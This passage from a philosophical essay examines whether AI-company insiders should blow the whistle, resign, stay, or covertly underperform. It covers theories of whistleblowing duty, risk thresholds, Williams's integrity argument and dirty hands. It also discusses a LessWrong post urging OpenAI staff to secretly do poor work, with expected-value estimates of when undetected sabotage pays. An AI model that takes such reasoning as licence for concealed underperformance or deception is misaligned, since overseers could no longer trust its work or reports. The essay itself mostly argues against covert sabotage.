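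The complicity theory also gives the strongest duties to people who may not be the best placed to warn anyone. It fits Wylie and Coxon well, since Wylie claimed that harvesting the profiles had been his idea and Coxon's work helped to make models more capable. But if a payroll clerk at the company found a copy of the training plan in a printer, she would have almost no duty under this theory to disclose it, even if she were the only person willing to, because her work contributes almost nothing to the run. She may still have an ordinary duty to warn people in danger, which the complicity theory doesn't explain.

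Resigning doesn't always relieve the researcher of the duty to disclose, because the company can still use her past work. If it is using her old test results to persuade the board that the run is safe, and she knows that the results don't support this, she has to correct the record whether she stays or goes.

### Ceva and Bocchiola's duty of members

In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018), the political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola argue that whistleblowing becomes a duty when it is part of how an organisation holds its members to account. They think much of the debate wrongly starts from the idea of the whistleblower as a lone dissenter. They accept that an individual act of dissent may be praiseworthy but isn't a duty.

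On this view, people who hold positions in an organisation have powers for particular purposes, and they must be able to justify to one another how they use them. When someone escapes that scrutiny, reporting it is part of everyone else's job. Bocchiola and Ceva, in *Whistleblowing, or the Resistance to Institutional Wrongdoing from Within*, describe such reporting as an ordinary way for an institution to examine and correct itself, which would make an internal report no more disloyal than an auditor's query.

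This means the researcher needs to show only that the people responsible for the run haven't answered for it properly, not that the run is dangerous. If her managers read her memo, gave their reasons and put both before the board, they have accounted for their decision, even if it was wrong. They would have failed to do so if they had removed her memo from the board's papers. The allegation that Sam Altman misstated which GPT-4 additions had passed a safety review fits this view well, because colleagues can't hold someone to account for releases he has misdescribed to them.

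The weakness is that a company can be fully accountable internally while it endangers people outside. Its directors might listen to the researcher and still vote for the training run because they all own shares. Ceva and Bocchiola write about *public* accountability, so their account may reach this case, but it would still need to explain what a private company owes the public beyond obeying the law. A published safety framework partly answers that question. If the company has told the public that it won't train models it can't monitor, outsiders can fairly ask why it is about to do so.

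*Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* raises objections to a similar theory by Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti, who treat corruption as a failure of accountability among officeholders. It argues that disclosure should remain a last resort, and that people in a hierarchy who have more power to resist bear more responsibility. The point about power seems right, since a director who can demand the missing memo has a heavier duty than an engineer who has only heard that it exists. The point about last resorts applies better to disclosure to newspapers than to internal reports, which ought to be routine.

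In a later survey, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, suggest using the last-resort view and the duty-based view together. That makes sense for the researcher, who can treat a report to the board as ordinary work and a disclosure to the press as something exceptional. The three accounts give different answers depending on what the company does:

| What happens | Preventing harm | Avoiding complicity | Accountability |
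|---|---|---|---|
| The board hears the researcher and openly approves the run | She may go public but doesn't have to | She must speak if the run is a serious wrong and her work contributes to it | She has no duty to report, because the managers have answered for the run |
| Managers hide her memo from the board | She must try the board herself first | The concealment may itself be a serious wrong | She must report it, starting with the board |
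| The company tells officials that her tests showed the method was safe, when they showed the opposite | She may go public if internal channels fail, and may have to, since she can document the lie | She must speak, because the company is using her work to deceive | She must report it |

The accounts differ most when a company openly approves a lawful but risky run, the case that worries many AI insiders, and much less when somebody lies about the risk.

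### Two acceptable risks that add up to an unacceptable one

So far the researcher has known which acts would break a duty, but insiders often don't. An insider may be unsure whether an old promise still binds her, or whether a colleague she is about to accuse did anything wrong.

This is especially difficult for people who believe in absolute constraints, which no amount of good can override. They can't forbid every act that might break one, because even driving a friend to the airport carries some risk of killing a pedestrian, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. An obvious solution is a risk limit, which forbids an act only if its chance of breaking the constraint is above, say, 5%.

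Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used an example to show what goes wrong. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier. He is permitted to shoot a deliberate killer but not someone unaware of the danger, and he can't be certain which kind either skier is.

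The researcher could face a less violent version of this problem. Suppose she has evidence that two managers hid a failed test, and she wants to name them to the Attorney General. Suppose also that each manager has an independent 4% chance of being innocent, and that accusing an innocent person breaks an absolute duty. Considered separately, each accusation carries a risk below the 5% limit, so she may make it. But the chance that at least one manager is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so she may not name both.

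Considering each accusation separately doesn't seem to solve her problem, because the number of letters she sends would then matter, which is hard to believe. Naming both men in one letter is a single act with a 7.84% risk, so the limit forbids it, but the limit would allow her to name them in two separate letters posted on the same afternoon.

One reply is that duties protect individuals rather than groups. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, by Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, grounds constraints in the standing of each person. On this view, each manager has a right that the researcher not run more than a 5% risk of wronging him. She runs only a 4% risk with each, so she may name both in one letter.

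The philosopher Michael Huemer objected that this makes it too easy to spread risk across many people. Suppose she could name 50 employees, each with a 4% chance of being innocent. The chance that she would wrong at least one of them is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%, and on average she would wrong two. The individual limit permits this, but forbids her from naming one manager who has a 6% chance of being innocent. The original problem also returns if she makes two separate accusations against the same man, each with a 4% chance of being false.

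Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, instead judges each choice separately. If the researcher can include or leave out each name, she makes two choices, even when she writes one letter. But if her only evidence is a single page that names both men, and she can't conceal either name, she has one choice, with a 7.84% risk, and may not send the page. So whether she may expose both managers depends on whether she *could* have exposed just one. Tarsney admits that this kind of result counts against his view.

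### Where should the risk limit be?

Anyone who sets the limit at 5% also has to explain why it isn't 4% or 10%. Tarsney tries to derive a limit rather than pick one, using cases in which a person isn't sure whether she has made a binding promise.

His argument can be applied to a former employee who signed an agreement under pressure. Someone offers her a fee for a talk about office life that the agreement would forbid, and she would give it only for the money. The possible outcomes, from worst to best, are breaking a binding promise, turning down a talk she was free to give, giving a talk she was free to give, and keeping a binding promise.

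Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agreement binds her. If she stays silent, she has a 50% chance of the best outcome and an equal chance of turning down the fee for nothing. If she gives the talk, she has a 50% chance of earning the fee innocently, which is the second-best outcome, and an equal chance of the worst. Whichever outcome she takes as the standard, silence is at least as likely as speaking to produce one that good or better, and sometimes more likely, so she should stay silent. If the chance that the agreement binds her is 49%, speaking gives her a 51% chance of one of the two best outcomes and silence gives her only 49%, so the argument no longer rules out giving the talk.

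This result assumes that keeping a binding promise is better than any ordinary benefit. But keeping a promise seems more like avoiding a wrong than achieving a great good. If she ranked keeping the promise equal to turning down the talk needlessly, the argument wouldn't rule out speaking even at 50%. Tarsney also recognises that the limit is far too high for serious wrongs. A judge can't ignore the duty not to punish innocent people whenever the chance of innocence is 49%. Tarsney therefore leaves room for stricter limits with some other basis.

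Instead of fixed limits, Seth Lazar defends a version of deontology that uses expected value, with a heavy penalty for breaking a constraint. Suppose naming a guilty manager is worth 10 and naming an innocent one is worth −100. With a 4% chance of innocence, each accusation has an expected value of 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 100 = 5.6. Two accusations have an expected value of 11.2 whether the insider sends them in one letter or two, so the number of envelopes no longer affects the result.

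The acceptable risk now depends on what is at stake. With these values, she may name a manager if the chance that he is innocent is below about 9%. If naming the guilty manager would prevent something worse, and is worth 50, she may name him if that chance is below about 33%. This is easier to defend than a 5% limit for every case, although she still has to decide how bad it is to accuse an innocent man.

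Tarsney thinks an approach like Lazar's gives up most of what made deontology distinctive. But it keeps one important part, because the penalty can attach to the researcher's *own* wrongs, so that she shouldn't break a promise merely to stop two colleagues from breaking theirs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar himself thinks the framework needs substantial changes, partly to allow for the idea that people don't always have to do what is best, which an insider with a family to support might well want.

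Other philosophers, including Hansson, doubt that probabilities and penalties can capture everything that matters. If the researcher carelessly accuses a manager who happens to be guilty, she has still treated him badly, because she was ready to ruin him without checking. A calculation based only on whether he was guilty doesn't count that mistreatment.

### Can an uncertain catastrophe override a promise?

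Most deontologists don't think promises of confidentiality are absolute. Threshold deontology is the view that a constraint holds until enough is at stake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, killing an innocent person is forbidden unless it would save 1,000 or more lives. The threshold is an amount of good, unlike the risk limit, which is a probability.

The threshold for breaking a promise to an employer must be much lower than the threshold for killing. Suppose that saving 100 lives is enough to justify breaking the promise. If the researcher were certain that a report would save 1,000 people, she could break it. But she thinks there is a 1% chance that the run leads to a disaster that kills a million people, and a 5% chance that her report would prevent the disaster if it were otherwise going to happen.

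She should count the lives her report would save in expectation, which is 0.05 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 500. The run would kill 10,000 people in expectation, but her report would probably not stop it. Saving 500 lives is still enough to override her promise, though not to justify killing someone. If her managers are right that the chance of disaster is only 0.1%, the figure falls to 50, and she should keep her word. She would also have to subtract any deaths the report might cause, for instance by helping a more reckless company.

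An unlikely threat can still justify breaking a promise. Suppose a man has promised his neighbour never to enter her house, and one night he smells smoke and thinks there is a one in ten chance that a child is asleep upstairs. He should obviously go in. A strict deontologist could object to using expected lives at all, and count a threat only if it is more likely than not, because otherwise people will break promises to prevent imaginary disasters. That threshold is too strict, because under it the possible danger to the child would not count.

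A fixed threshold also creates an arbitrary cutoff. If it is exactly 100 lives, the researcher must keep her promise when 99 are at stake but may break it when one more person is in danger. A gradual version, in which the case for keeping the promise weakens as the stakes rise, seems better. Doubt about whether the promise binds her should also lower the threshold. If there is only a 40% chance that an agreement she made under pressure binds her at all, it would be reasonable to require about 40 lives instead of 100.

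The more serious worry is that a large enough disaster can meet the threshold however small its probability. A model by Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach offers one answer. In it, each additional life saved adds less value than the one before, and the total can't exceed a fixed ceiling. If no number of lives saved can be worth more than 100, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000, then nobody may knowingly kill an innocent person to save others, however many there are. Someone may still run a risk of up to 10% of killing an innocent person if enough lives are at stake. An insider who accepted this model couldn't justify every possible act on the grounds that it might save eight billion people.

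Near the model's ceiling, it makes almost no difference whether a disaster kills a million people or everyone, which is hard to accept. It may be better to put no ceiling on the stakes but require that the probability rest on something a sceptical colleague could examine. The researcher's 1% would then count only if she could point to test results or a flaw in the monitoring plan, not just to a feeling that the company is reckless.

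So the risk of a catastrophe can sometimes justify breaking a promise of confidentiality, but only as far as necessary. If reporting to the Attorney General without the technical method would do nearly as much good as publishing the whole plan, the insider is still bound by her promise not to publish. She is also still bound to wait for the board if it will meet well before the run begins.

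## Is personal integrity a reason to act, whatever the effect?

An insider may want to leave her company even if she expects her departure to change nothing. She may feel that she can't go on being part of what it does. A consequentialist will find this hard to understand, since somebody else will soon do the same work, perhaps with less care.

Bernard Williams, the philosopher who imagined the painter leaving for Tahiti, gave the best-known defence of taking that feeling seriously. It appears in "A Critique of Utilitarianism", his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973).

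### George and Jim

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will continue its work whether or not he joins, and that the job will otherwise go to a rival who would pursue the research with more zeal. He admits that he wants George there partly because this rival alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

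Jim is on a botanical expedition when he arrives by accident in a small South American town. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty local people, chosen at random, to discourage protests against the government. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of killing one of them. If he does, the other nineteen will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers, and the prisoners are begging him to accept.

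A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and would, Williams thinks, find both answers obvious. Williams thinks the answer is wrong for George but probably right for Jim, so he isn't claiming that people should always refuse to do something terrible to prevent something worse. But he doesn't find the answer obvious in Jim's case, and he denies that anyone could find out whether it is right just by asking the utilitarian's questions.

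Williams doesn't fully explain why the cases differ. He asks how far an objection to killing people is an objection to their being killed, whoever kills them. If Jim mostly objects to people being killed, shooting one person to save nineteen fits his objection fairly well. Williams also suggests it may matter that the people in danger are real and standing in front of Jim. They want him to accept, and rightly have no interest in his integrity. Nobody in George's case is begging him to take the job, and his wife has some reason to care whether he can live with taking it.

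### Projects and responsibility

Consequentialists care about the outcome, whoever produces it. Williams argues that this makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, an idea he calls negative responsibility. On this view, if Jim refuses, he is responsible for the twenty deaths, although Pedro fires the gun.

Williams accepts that the victims' relatives could truthfully tell Jim, "You could have prevented it." But Jim wouldn't have made Pedro shoot. If the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, because he and Pedro have their own aims, and Jim's refusal only leaves them free to act on those aims. Similarly, if the safety researcher resigns and her managers then cancel her tests, that decision is theirs.

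Williams's argument centers on projects, his term for the things people are trying to do, from feeding their families to ending a war. Some projects are commitments, around which a person has built a life. A utilitarian has to count the satisfaction from her own commitment alongside everyone else's satisfactions, and give the commitment up when that would produce a greater total. Because the total depends partly on what other people want, a rival's enthusiasm for weapons research would decide what George does with his own life. Williams says this turns a person into "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and the best available result. He calls it an attack on integrity in the most literal sense, because it separates people from the convictions behind their actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, much of his work was an attempt to see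 how moral theory could avoid this.

The argument has a gap. If George's project is to rid the world of biological weapons, he might serve it better by taking the job and working slowly than by refusing. His refusal makes sense only if his commitment includes not working on such weapons himself.

AI insiders can differ in the same way, so personal integrity doesn't automatically favour resigning. It gives someone who has resolved never to help build a model that nobody can control a reason to leave a company that is about to train one, but someone who has spent ten years trying to make AI safe may feel that leaving would betray that work.

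### Is it self-indulgent to refuse?

If Jim refuses to shoot the man, twenty people die, and a critic could say that he cares more about his own purity than about their lives. Williams calls this charge the squeamishness appeal and admits that it is powerful and unsettling. He replies that the critic treats Jim's reluctance as a nasty experience Jim would like to avoid, whereas to Jim it expresses the thought that shooting the man would be wrong. The charge may lead Jim to reconsider that thought, but it doesn't show whether the thought is true.

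In a later essay, Williams added that people who act with integrity usually aren't thinking about their integrity. George refuses because of what the weapons are for. If he refused mainly to protect his opinion of himself, the charge of self-indulgence would be fair. The researcher could ask herself whether she would still worry about the training run once her name was off it. If not, she is probably protecting her self-image.

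Another objection is that people can commit themselves to terrible things. An engineer may have wanted since childhood to build the first superintelligence, and a regulator who stops him would separate him from his deepest convictions too. Williams doesn't limit commitments to admirable ones, since he lists "one's own genius" and "the pursuit of danger" among them. He could reply that he was showing what utilitarians get wrong about commitments, not claiming that a commitment always justifies acting on it. That seems right, but then sincerity isn't enough. George's refusal is defensible because there is a strong case against biological weapons, and the researcher needs a case against the training run as well as a deep conviction.

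Utilitarians can also accept that George would be miserable in the laboratory and count his misery against taking the job. Williams replies that such feelings are often too small to matter, since Jim's distress is one man's feelings against nineteen lives. He also questions why utilitarians should count them at all. If taking the job is best before anyone considers George's feelings, his guilt rests on what utilitarians regard as a mistake.

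Williams imagines a majority so prejudiced that the presence of a harmless minority upsets them. If utilitarians count that discomfort, it could justify removing the minority, but if they ignore discomfort that comes from mistaken moral views, they should ignore George's discomfort too.

Peter Railton offered consequentialists a better reply in the 1980s. He argued that they needn't always calculate the effects of their actions, because people with firm attachments may do more good overall than people who are always ready to drop them. A company is probably safer if its staff would never falsify a safety test than if they reconsider each time. On this view, it can be good that George is the kind of person who refuses, even if taking the job would have been better this time.

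But Railton's consequentialist still has to say that George did the wrong thing, which Williams denies. In *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, Venkatesh defends utilitarianism against three influential objections, the first of which is the integrity objection. Williams seems to have shown that a commitment is more than a strong preference, but he hasn't shown, or claimed to show, how much harm a person may leave unprevented for the sake of one.

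### Dirty hands

If Jim shoots one prisoner and saves nineteen, a utilitarian will say he has nothing to feel guilty about. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued in *Political Action* (1973) that an act can be right and still leave the person who did it guilty of a wrong. He called this the problem of dirty hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* explains that the name comes from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre.

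In one of Walzer's examples, a decent candidate can win an important election only by promising school building contracts to a dishonest local party boss. In another, a newly elected leader orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs will go off within the next day. The leader believes that torture is always wrong. Walzer thinks he may be right to give the order, but that he commits a moral crime by giving it, and that feeling sad about it isn't enough.

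Utilitarians can explain the leader's guilt as useful, because people who feel guilty about breaking good rules won't break them lightly. Walzer replies that this explanation is self-defeating, because a leader who believed that his guilt was only useful, and that he had done nothing wrong, would probably stop feeling it.

Walzer also describes a firing squad in which some of the rifles contain blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he killed the prisoner. If the soldiers think the execution is just, the trick spares them needless distress. But if one of them believes the prisoner is innocent and still takes comfort from the blanks, Walzer doubts that he holds the belief seriously. An engineer may be in a similar position if he thinks his company is endangering everyone but feels better because two thousand other people worked on the model.

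Walzer also distrusts the leader who does terrible things and tells everyone how much he suffers for them, because that leader decides for himself how much he should suffer. An AI executive who talks about his fear of extinction while training the next model may be sincere, but his distress doesn't make anyone safer. Walzer would prefer a penalty or penance that fits the wrong, though he admits that there is usually nobody to impose one. An insider who breaks a promise in order to give a warning could do more than apologise, for instance by helping colleagues who lose their jobs as a result.

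The survey *50 Years of Dirty Hands* (Nick and de Wijze, 2023) opens with Walzer's remark that "it is by his dirty hands that we know" the moral politician. Insiders should be careful with this idea, because people can also feel guilty about acts that were never justified. Walzer points out that politicians can't be certain their methods are the best way to get the results they want, so some of their crimes are ones they only *think* they ought to commit. He also denies that a good result would clear them. Likewise, an insider who lies to her managers is still guilty of lying even if she turns out to be right about the danger.

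Walzer thinks people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things. A politician has given up some of that right by running for office. So a graduate can turn down a job at an AI company for that reason alone, but a director who has accepted the power to stop a dangerous project can't refuse to use it just because the vote would be unpleasant.

### Should the safety researcher stay?

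The researcher's position resembles George's, since she dislikes what her employer is doing and somebody less worried may replace her. But there are differences.

| | George | Jim | The researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work or act | Research into chemical and biological warfare | Shooting one prisoner | Testing a model that she thinks the company shouldn't train |
| What happens if he or she refuses | A keener rival takes the job | Pedro kills all twenty | The company may hire someone less worried, or nobody |
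| How anyone benefits if he or she accepts | The research goes more slowly | Nineteen people live | She may find a danger or change a decision |
| What Williams thinks of accepting | Wrong | Probably right | |

Her job is easier to defend than George's, because she hopes to do good by working well, whereas he would do good by being less effective than his rival. But nobody can promise her a result as definite as the one the captain offers Jim.

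The researcher also has more choices than George. Williams admits that examples like George's arbitrarily restrict what people can do. The researcher can move to a nonprofit, transfer to another team, or stay and say publicly what she thinks, as Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks did after Jacob Coxon resigned.

The case for staying is that she keeps her access to the plans and her chance to influence them. She can still resign later, whereas if she leaves now she may never get back in. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind defended this view in a 2025 debate on LessWrong about whether worried staff should publicly support a ban on building artificial general intelligence. He didn't think a ban was politically realistic. He also thought speaking out would either go unnoticed or annoy the people he needed to persuade, such as the engineers who could adopt safer methods and the executives who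 would make decisions in a crisis. He said a company that is cautious with the press may still listen to its safety staff, because different people deal with each. He asked his critics to remember that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis" before they accused him of corruption.

That is a fair request, and his account of how large companies work is believable. But outsiders can't check how much influence he has, and even an insider may struggle to judge her own. The researcher could list the decisions that went differently last year because of her. If she can't think of any, she is relying on the hope that she will have influence later.

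The first reason for her to leave is that she contributes to the company's work. Her tests may help the company release a model it would otherwise have had to hold back, and if she thinks training the model is a serious wrong, she may be complicit in it.

She may also change, and her freedom to resign later is worth little if she loses the will to use it. The two people who started the debate argued that a company can gradually narrow what an employee feels able to do, through concessions that each seem sensible at the time. Someone who joined to change the company may end up staying only because her replacement might be worse. If each of ten changes cuts the remaining monitoring by 7%, only about 48% of the original is left, though no single change seemed worth resigning over.

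They suggested that anyone thinking of joining ask herself how surprised she would be to find, years later, that she had left with regret or had pushed less hard than she planned. Someone already at the company could write down now which decision would make her resign, and give a copy to a friend who doesn't work there.

One participant had felt a vague fear of speaking publicly while working at OpenAI, and to a lesser extent at DeepMind. In hindsight, he thought there was often nothing specific he should have feared. Others seem to have felt freer, since several employees of AI companies criticised the race in replies to the original post. One of them, who worked at Anthropic, said that expressing such views inside the company had few social consequences, but didn't expect that to be true everywhere.

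Finally, her presence may make the company look safer than it is. Politicians and journalists may assume the danger is under control because respected safety researchers work there. The DeepMind researcher accepted part of this argument. He said people who heard him in an interview might wrongly think he was telling them everything he believed, and that this was a real drawback but worth accepting. He doubted that a mass resignation would change much, because companies could describe much of their ordinary training work to politicians as safety research.

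He may be right about that, but this mostly harms the listener who has been misled. Williams thought George's decision was too private to set an example for anyone. A well-known safety researcher's decision can set an example, so if she stays, she has a reason to correct the impression that she approves. The people who started the debate mostly wanted this too, since they praised those who work at the companies and speak publicly against the race. If the company would punish her for one honest sentence about the danger, that is a strong reason to doubt how much influence she has.

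### Anthropic's founders

Anthropic is the largest test of the argument for influence. OpenAI researchers who had left after disputes with the company's leaders founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, who said his essay wasn't balanced, argued that they had in effect been moderate accelerationists, people who speed up AI while giving safety as a reason.

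Much of the critic's case concerns what Anthropic's founders did before they left OpenAI. Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao, whose reporting the critic used, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand advanced chips at once, although some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach. He wanted OpenAI to get ahead and then hold the model back while researchers made it safe. Instead, OpenAI soon sold access to it, and researchers at rival companies began asking for the resources to build their own. The critic thinks Anthropic repeated the pattern. It held back its first Claude model in 2022, but by the next spring it was telling investors that it planned a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day.

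The best answer is that powerful models were coming anyway, and a careful company can influence the others only if it keeps up with them. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 on when it would need stronger safeguards, OpenAI and DeepMind published their own. Altman also matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators access. Some defenders add that a slower start would have let unused computing power build up, making later progress more sudden.

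The argument about computing power is weak, because any company could use it to justify going faster, and buying more chips encourages manufacturers to make more. The influence on other companies seems real, although the critic considers the policies far too lenient. Whether that influence outweighs the acceleration depends on how soon somebody else would have built a model like GPT-3. The critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but nobody can check this. He is more convincing when he makes the narrower claim that the founders' concern for safety didn't stop them from speeding up the technology they feared. A researcher who trusts her own good intentions could make the same mistake.

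### Leaving to stay out of it and leaving to change it

An insider who says she is leaving on principle may mean that she won't take part in what the company is doing, or that she wants to stop it. These aims need different arguments.

An insider who only wants to stop taking part succeeds on the day she leaves. She doesn't need to predict what the company will do next. She still has a reason to leave if her replacement might be worse, though that may count against going. She can leave without telling the press, but she does have to give up the work itself. An engineer who resigns because he thinks training certain models is wrong, then trains similar ones for a competitor, is still doing what he objected to.

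If she leaves to change what happens, she should judge leaving by its likely effects, which depend on who replaces her, when she goes and what she asks for. A vague farewell letter like Mrinank Sharma's is a poor way to change a company's policy, though it is no failure if the writer only wanted to get out. Anthropic's founders also left to change how companies develop AI, so their principles alone aren't enough to defend what they built afterwards.

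Many people who resign want both. The researcher could ask herself whether she would still resign if nobody noticed, and whether she would stay if her managers agreed to fix the monitoring. If she would stay, she should probably ask them to fix it before she resigns.

Personal integrity gives her a reason to refuse the work even when refusing changes nothing. It gives her much less reason to leak the training plan, because she can stay out of the training run without leaking anything, and a leak would impose new risks on people who had no say in it. To justify a leak, she has to argue that it would probably help those people.

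## Can covert action for a good end be justified?

An insider who objects to her company's work could also keep her job and salary but secretly do the work badly. In early March 2026, a post on LessWrong, *OpenAI employees*, urged OpenAI's staff to do roughly that. According to the writer, the company had just agreed to do work for the US military that Anthropic had refused on ethical grounds. Some people were saying that everyone at OpenAI had a duty to quit, but the writer thought they only had a duty to stop doing good work.

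On this view, customers who cancelled their subscriptions would barely affect OpenAI, because most of its money came from investors who hoped to replace human workers with AI. Staff could do more, at little risk, because anyone fired would easily find another job. Several commenters objected strongly. Between them, these critics and the post's defenders made most of the main arguments about covert underperformance.

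### What did OpenAI's employees agree to?

One critic said that every contract has a hidden clause, "I am not trying to screw you over with this agreement." An employee who secretly works badly breaks that clause with the person who hired her, and does so again each day with colleagues who think she is on their side. A defender of the post replied that hurting OpenAI isn't the same as hurting people, because everyone, including the company's own workers, would be better off if it slowed down. The critic called this self-deception.

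Another commenter thought the critic was asking too much, because employees agree to do certain work for pay, not to adopt the chief executive's goals, and written contracts exist to make obligations explicit. The commenter added that nobody thinks an engineer acts dishonourably by accepting a promotion to management when she will be worse at the new job. The critic answered that companies like OpenAI recruit people to a mission, so their staff agree to more than a waiter does.

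The commenter seems right that an engineer may work for the money without caring whether the company succeeds. But secretly working against an employer's aims is different from not sharing them. If the safety researcher takes a salary for running tests and deliberately runs them badly, she hasn't done even the work she was paid for.

The post also argued that OpenAI's leaders broke the agreement first, by recruiting people to an open, charitable project, then turning it into a business and finally taking on military work. The critic accepted this as a legitimate point, but said that anyone who proposes sabotage has to set out such evidence in detail. Otherwise people could make the same appeal against any unpopular company. Even if the leaders did break the agreement, staff would still owe their colleagues honesty.

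The writer compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. The writer argued that someone who always cooperates is easy to exploit, so Altman deserved betrayal in return. A commenter replied with a version in which players sometimes betray each other by accident. If both copy the other's last move, one accident starts an endless exchange of betrayals, and each player can truthfully say that the other keeps betraying them. Players do better if they sometimes forgive a betrayal.

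OpenAI's move into military work was hardly an accident, but the comparison with the game still fails. Retaliation in the game works because the other player sees it and has a reason to behave better. If the company never learns that anyone is retaliating, the retaliation gives it no reason to change.

### Doing less and pretending to do more

One commenter suggested that the critics had never heard of a work-to-rule strike, in which employees do only what their contracts require. Another thought such a strike was probably justified if the employer was evil, since nobody has to lie, but that dishonest sabotage was dubious, at least in OpenAI's case. The post itself recommended a mixture of the two.

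A work-to-rule strike is normally open, so the employer knows why work has slowed and can negotiate, discipline workers or hire others. The researcher can do something similar on her own by telling her manager that she will no longer work weekends on the training run.

Suppose an employee stops working weekends without explaining why. She hasn't deceived anyone, because she never promised her weekends and people are entitled to keep some reasons to themselves. A reasonable test for covert underperformance is whether she would have to lie to keep going if her manager asked, "Are you still trying to do the job well?" By this test, merely losing enthusiasm isn't wrong, but reporting that she has checked work she never looked at deceives the people who will rely on it.

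### Would safety suffer most?

The people who worry most about AI are the most likely to respond to an appeal like this, and many of them work on safety. Suppose a company has 80 people making its models more capable and 20 making them safer. If the post persuades 2 of the 80 and 6 of the 20 to do nothing useful, the company loses 2.5% of its capabilities work and 30% of its safety work.

A commenter similarly predicted that some staff would stop and others wouldn't, making the system less safe without slowing it down. Another called deliberately poor work on alignment (the effort to give AI systems the goals people intend) "literally one of the worst things one could do". A bad safety test can also be worse than no test. If the researcher refuses to run one, managers know it hasn't been done, but if she secretly runs it badly, they may trust the result and release a dangerous model.

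An insider could avoid this problem by underperforming only on capabilities work. The commenter who defended safety work feared that this would help Google DeepMind or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, overtake OpenAI, and trusted neither to do better. Someone else compared AI development to a race in which banning two of the three fastest runners would probably make the winning time slower. With weaker rivals, DeepMind might also be under less pressure to hurry.

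The comparison leaves out that AI researchers, money and chips can move to another team, while a banned runner's ability can't be transferred. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, wrote in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that impeding one company doesn't change the course of AI development. He was arguing against violence, but his reasons apply here too. He thought that if one company failed, others would buy its chips, and that shutting down 5% of AI research would delay disaster by less than 5% because many researchers work in parallel.

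He may be too pessimistic, since a short delay could be valuable if it gave governments time to pass a law. But the claim that slowing OpenAI benefits *everyone* needs much more support than the post's defenders gave it. A few unproductive employees would probably cause only a very small delay, and nobody knows which company would gain from it.

### If the company finds out

Even if a covert act would do some good, a consequentialist who gives promises no weight in themselves can still object to it. The most obvious reason is that people who discover the act will trust other safety staff less.

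In an invented example, the researcher's covert act would do good worth 10. If the company discovers it, managers will cut the access of the next 20 safety staff by 5%. Each would otherwise do work worth 20, so the total loss is 20 × 20 × 0.05 = 20. If p is the probability of discovery, the act's expected value is 10 − 20p.

The act's expected value is zero when p is 50% and +8 when p is 10%. In the second case, a consequentialist who considers only this effect should go ahead and put some effort into not getting caught.

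The 10% chance of discovery may be too low, though, because covert underperformance usually goes on for a long time. If she needs 14 weeks to achieve the good worth 10, and each week carries an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that she is discovered at some point is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. The expected value is then slightly negative.

People may also react more harshly to a betrayal that was hard to detect. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016) compares wrongdoing that has a 50% chance of coming to light with wrongdoing that has a 5% chance. He gives several reasons to expect the response to the second, if discovered, to be up to ten times as strong. A punishment has to be about ten times as large to deter people who are a tenth as likely to get caught. Hidden offences also come to light less often, so each one that does has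 more influence on what people believe. And many people think the best evidence of someone's character is how she behaves when she expects to get away with it.

If the response grows by the full ten times, the researcher gains nothing from better concealment. With a 5% chance of discovery, the loss on discovery is 200 instead of 20, so the expected value is 10 − 0.05 × 200 = 0, the same as with a 50% chance. For the loss to be that large, managers would have to halve the later staff's access, which is plausible if they had just learned that someone on the safety team had been deceiving them for a year.

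The later staff's work is worth 400 in total, so managers can't destroy more than that, even by taking away all their access. If the chance of discovery is 1%, the expected loss is at most 4, and the act still has an expected net benefit of at least 6. So a consequentialist needs some other reason to reject an act that will almost certainly stay secret.

### Distrusting one's own reasons

One such reason is that the 10 may be wrong. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that people run on "corrupted hardware", meaning that evolution has shaped them to sometimes sincerely believe they are acting for the group's good when they mostly benefit themselves. A revolutionary may honestly believe the country would be better off if he seized power, just as earlier revolutionaries believed before power corrupted them.

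If this is true, the fact that a betrayal seems justified is weak evidence that it is. Yudkowsky therefore defends a rule that looks contradictory: for the good of the tribe, people shouldn't cheat to seize power even when cheating would benefit the tribe. He considered saying "when it *seems* to benefit the tribe", but thought people would reply that in their case it really would.

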